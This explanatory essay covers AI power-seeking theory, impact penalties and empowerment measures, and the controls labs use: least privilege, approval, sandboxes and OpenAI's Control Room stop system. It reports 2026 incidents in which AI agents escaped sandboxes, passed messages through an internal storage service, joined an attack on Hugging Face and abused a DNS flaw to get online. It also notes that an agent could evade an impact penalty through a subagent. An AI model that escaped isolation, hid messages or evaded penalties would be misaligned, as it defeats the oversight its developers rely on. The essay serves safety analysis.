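Yudkowsky's argument needs a reason why an AI would use its abilities against people. One answer is that money, access and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) made this precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define power as a system's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, its power in a situation s is

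power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now under a given goal, and V(s) is the largest total reward the system could collect from s onwards. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the system gets regardless of what it does next, and the fraction in front turns a long-run total into an average per step.

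Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and settle permanently into one of three other states. Each goal assigns each of the four final states a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent is switched off, it has no choices left, so its reward averages 1/2 across goals. If it stays on, it can pick the best of the three states, which raises the average to 3/4, so it has more power when it stays on.

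A perfectly rational, patient agent would choose whichever of the four states is best for its goal. Each state is equally likely to be the best, and only one of them is being switched off, so the agent avoids being switched off for three goals in four. Most goals are easier to reach with more options, so the agent would do this even if it didn't fear death or want to rule anyone.

The main theorem generalises this. Suppose the options that one action leaves open include a copy of the options that another leaves open. Then, for any goal, the first action is at least as good as the second under at least half of the ways of shuffling the goal's rewards among the states. The theorem applies to a finite, fully known world and an agent that makes the best possible choices.

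Those conditions limit how far the theorem applies to real AI systems. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they could aim for the one goal in four that favours the off switch. Training also doesn't produce perfect maximisers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extended the result to imperfect decision-makers whose choices shift easily when their goals change. Turner has since cautioned against reading this work as a prediction about trained systems. The theorem explains why an AI wouldn't need any special malice to seek power, but it doesn't estimate how likely the next AI model is to do so.

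### Charging the agent for changes in its power

If power can be measured, a designer can penalise changes in it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) proposes a score of this form:

score = reward − weight × average absolute change in ability to reach other goals

The designer picks a set of other goals, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates how well it could pursue that goal after taking the action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of these differences, whether they are gains or losses.

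Suppose the home assistant can either remind the woman to pay a bill or take over her bank account and pay everything itself. In this example, which uses invented figures, the reminder has a benefit of 4 and the takeover has a benefit of 10. The reminder changes the assistant's ability to achieve three other goals by +1, −2 and 0, an average absolute change of 1. The takeover changes it by +20, +10 and −6, an average absolute change of 12.

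| Weight | Reminder | Taking over the account | Doing nothing | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | Takes over the account |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Sends the reminder |
| 5 | −1 | −50 | 0 | Nothing |

The assistant chooses the reminder at any weight between about 0.55 and 4. Below that range it takes over the account, and above it the assistant does nothing. The range is wide because the two acts differ so much in how they change the assistant's abilities. If taking over the account changed those abilities by only 2, the assistant would not choose the reminder at any weight. It would take over the account at every weight below 5 and do nothing above 5.

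The penalty has to count gained abilities as well as lost ones. If it counted only losses, the takeover's average change would be 2 and its score at a weight of 1 would be 8, so the assistant would take over the account.

In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues' agent reached its target while avoiding irreversible side effects, such as pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports similar success in a larger game, where a single random goal was enough to calculate the penalty. These results are encouraging, but they come from simple worlds, where an agent can estimate its abilities far more easily than it could in a real home.

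The penalty measures how large a change is, not whether it is good. Suppose a thief has the woman's bank card, and the assistant could move her savings to a safe account. If the transfer also has a benefit of 10 and a change of 12, a weight of 1 blocks it too. A pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense is an enormous change by definition, so any weight low enough to permit one would also permit many other actions.

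Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that an agent could also get around the penalty by building a second agent to act on its behalf while the first agent's measured abilities stayed the same.

### Protecting people's options

The penalty protects people only indirectly, by holding the agent's abilities steady. Other methods measure what people can do. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much their choices can affect what happens next.

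When each action has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. A woman who can reach any of eight places with her walking frame has 3 bits of empowerment. If a robot pushes the frame out of reach and leaves her stuck in her chair, she can reach only one place and has 0 bits. This measure would therefore detect a harm that the robot's force sensor misses. The robot can also use it to help her without guessing where she wants to go.

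Leaving decisions to the person makes the assistant somewhat less helpful. If she always wants to go to the kitchen, a robot that took her there would be quicker. More options can also be a burden, and a new way to hurt herself raises the measure as much as a new way to see her friends.

An assistant that helps one person can also harm another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, tested assistants in grid worlds with two people. An assistant that increased one person's empowerment could greatly reduce the other person's influence and rewards, for example by moving obstacles out of the user's way and into the bystander's. Assistants that considered both people's empowerment harmed the bystander less, but the user got less reward.

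In some homes, an assistant can't give one person more control without leaving another with less. If the woman's nephew asks for control of her door lock and her post, granting it gives him more options and her fewer, and deepens the dependence that Pettit calls domination. We can't use a single number for "human empowerment" to decide which of them the assistant should serve.

### Permissions, delays and approval

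Nobody yet knows how to calculate a real agent's power reliably, so companies mostly use cruder limits. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles, including least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight, in a companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They note that the evidence for these principles varies a lot in maturity and is weakest where many agents work together.

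Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task needs. The home assistant can buy the woman's tablets with a £50 prepaid card that works only at her pharmacy, so it doesn't need her bank password. The bank enforces the limit, so she can't lose more than £50 through the card, whatever goes wrong with the assistant. The drawback is that the assistant can't make the occasional purchase that costs more or comes from another shop.

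Making an AI agent's actions reversible keeps more of its help than forbidding them. An assistant could be free to pay any bill if each payment waited a day before leaving the user's account. This protects the user only if somebody checks the payments during that day, and it delays urgent ones. Some actions can't be undone. Locking a door again doesn't remove a burglar who has already entered, and nobody can make a nosy relative forget a message about the user's health.

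Human approval suits acts like these. Suppose the assistant takes 200 steps a day and the woman needs 20 seconds to review each one. Approving them all would take her over an hour, and she would soon press "yes" without reading, like the nurses who override their pumps. If the assistant asks only about the five steps she couldn't reverse, she spends less than two minutes and is more likely to notice a bad step.

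A person who carefully reviews an AI assistant's actions can still approve something harmful. She usually relies on the assistant's own description of an action, which may leave something out. A harmful plan can also consist of steps that each look harmless, such as reading the door code on Monday and sending a message on Tuesday.

Isolation is the strictest of these limits, and developers rely on it when they test models whose disposition they don't yet trust. They run the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no access to the internet or other systems. A perfect sandbox would prevent an agent from hurting anyone outside it, but would also keep it from ordering tablets, looking anything up online or repairing a customer's website.

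### When isolation failed

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when a sandbox failed during OpenAI's tests of how well its models could break into computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. 日本時事新聞 reports that the agents used an internal service for storing software components as a message board and as a route to the internet.

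OpenAI's account comes from the company responsible, but outsiders also investigated. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

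Dividing work among separate agents provided little protection once the agents found somewhere to leave messages, which is relevant to Drexler's proposal. It is an imperfect test of his idea because most of the activity came from one research model, while Drexler had in mind varied services with different tasks.

People disagree about what the incident implies for AI takeover. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but without the ambition to take over or the view that humans were obstacles (Christiano and Wiblin). Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which disclaims any special knowledge of AI, sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The dispute about volition matters less than it seems, because agents that were only pursuing a better test score still broke into another company, as Turner and colleagues' theorem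 would lead one to expect of a very capable system with an ordinary goal.

Other failures had simpler causes. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by a manager at a security company, notes that in some 2026 incidents the developers told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left a route to the internet open. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations in three incidents during security tests. These cases are stronger evidence of poor isolation than of AI that can escape any sandbox. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

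A second escape at OpenAI was smaller but came after the company had strengthened its controls. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI had announced in August that it would halt any flagged process unless staff could confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. If that rule already covered this job, OpenAI stopped the agent about two hours late.

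### OpenAI's layers

On 18 November, OpenAI described its current limits in *Managing frontier AI risk*. So that one layer can catch what another misses, the company uses four: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The emphasis on each layer changes as a model moves towards release. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's account.

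| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In a sandbox, cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | On real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Trained behaviour, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | With many users and tasks | Trained behaviour, classifiers and later investigation |

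OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet rely on trained behaviour alone to prevent harm during research, so its main protection is to isolate the model in a sandbox. Once the model starts doing real work for staff, it needs access to the company's code and messages, and isolation can no longer be the main protection. OpenAI requires further tests before a model leaves the sandbox. Even so, giving the model this access supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, because the company depends more on the model's disposition as it asks the model for more help.

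For research jobs, OpenAI has built a central stop system called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each job gets an identification number when it starts.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid.
3. To stop the job, a monitoring system asks Control Room to cancel the number.
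4. The model then produces nothing more for that job, within at most 35 seconds.

If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, so research stops instead of continuing unsupervised. The check also doesn't depend on code written by individual researchers. This is a sound design, and stopping is a safe fallback for most research jobs, though not for an insulin pump. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came after the alarm, so a faster switch would have helped only if the decision had been faster too.

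These limits delay development and require more computing power. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the September escape, it halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI estimates that the new controls add about 20% to the computing power it needs during development, eWeek reports. For a company that can afford it, avoiding another incident like July's is worth that increase, provided the controls work.

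The evidence that these limits work comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company reports that it monitors all use of its most advanced models in research and by staff, and that it keeps testing its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It has not published a figure for how often the models escape. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, the structured arguments that the aviation and nuclear power industries use to show that a system is safe.

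On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their findings are still to come. It also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that a court has yet to assess these allegations.

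The agreements leave the assessors fairly free. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

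Apollo will test the claim, among others, that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine their developers while staff were using them for real work. Such an attempt would be harder to contain than one in the laboratory, because by then the models can reach the internet and the company's own code.
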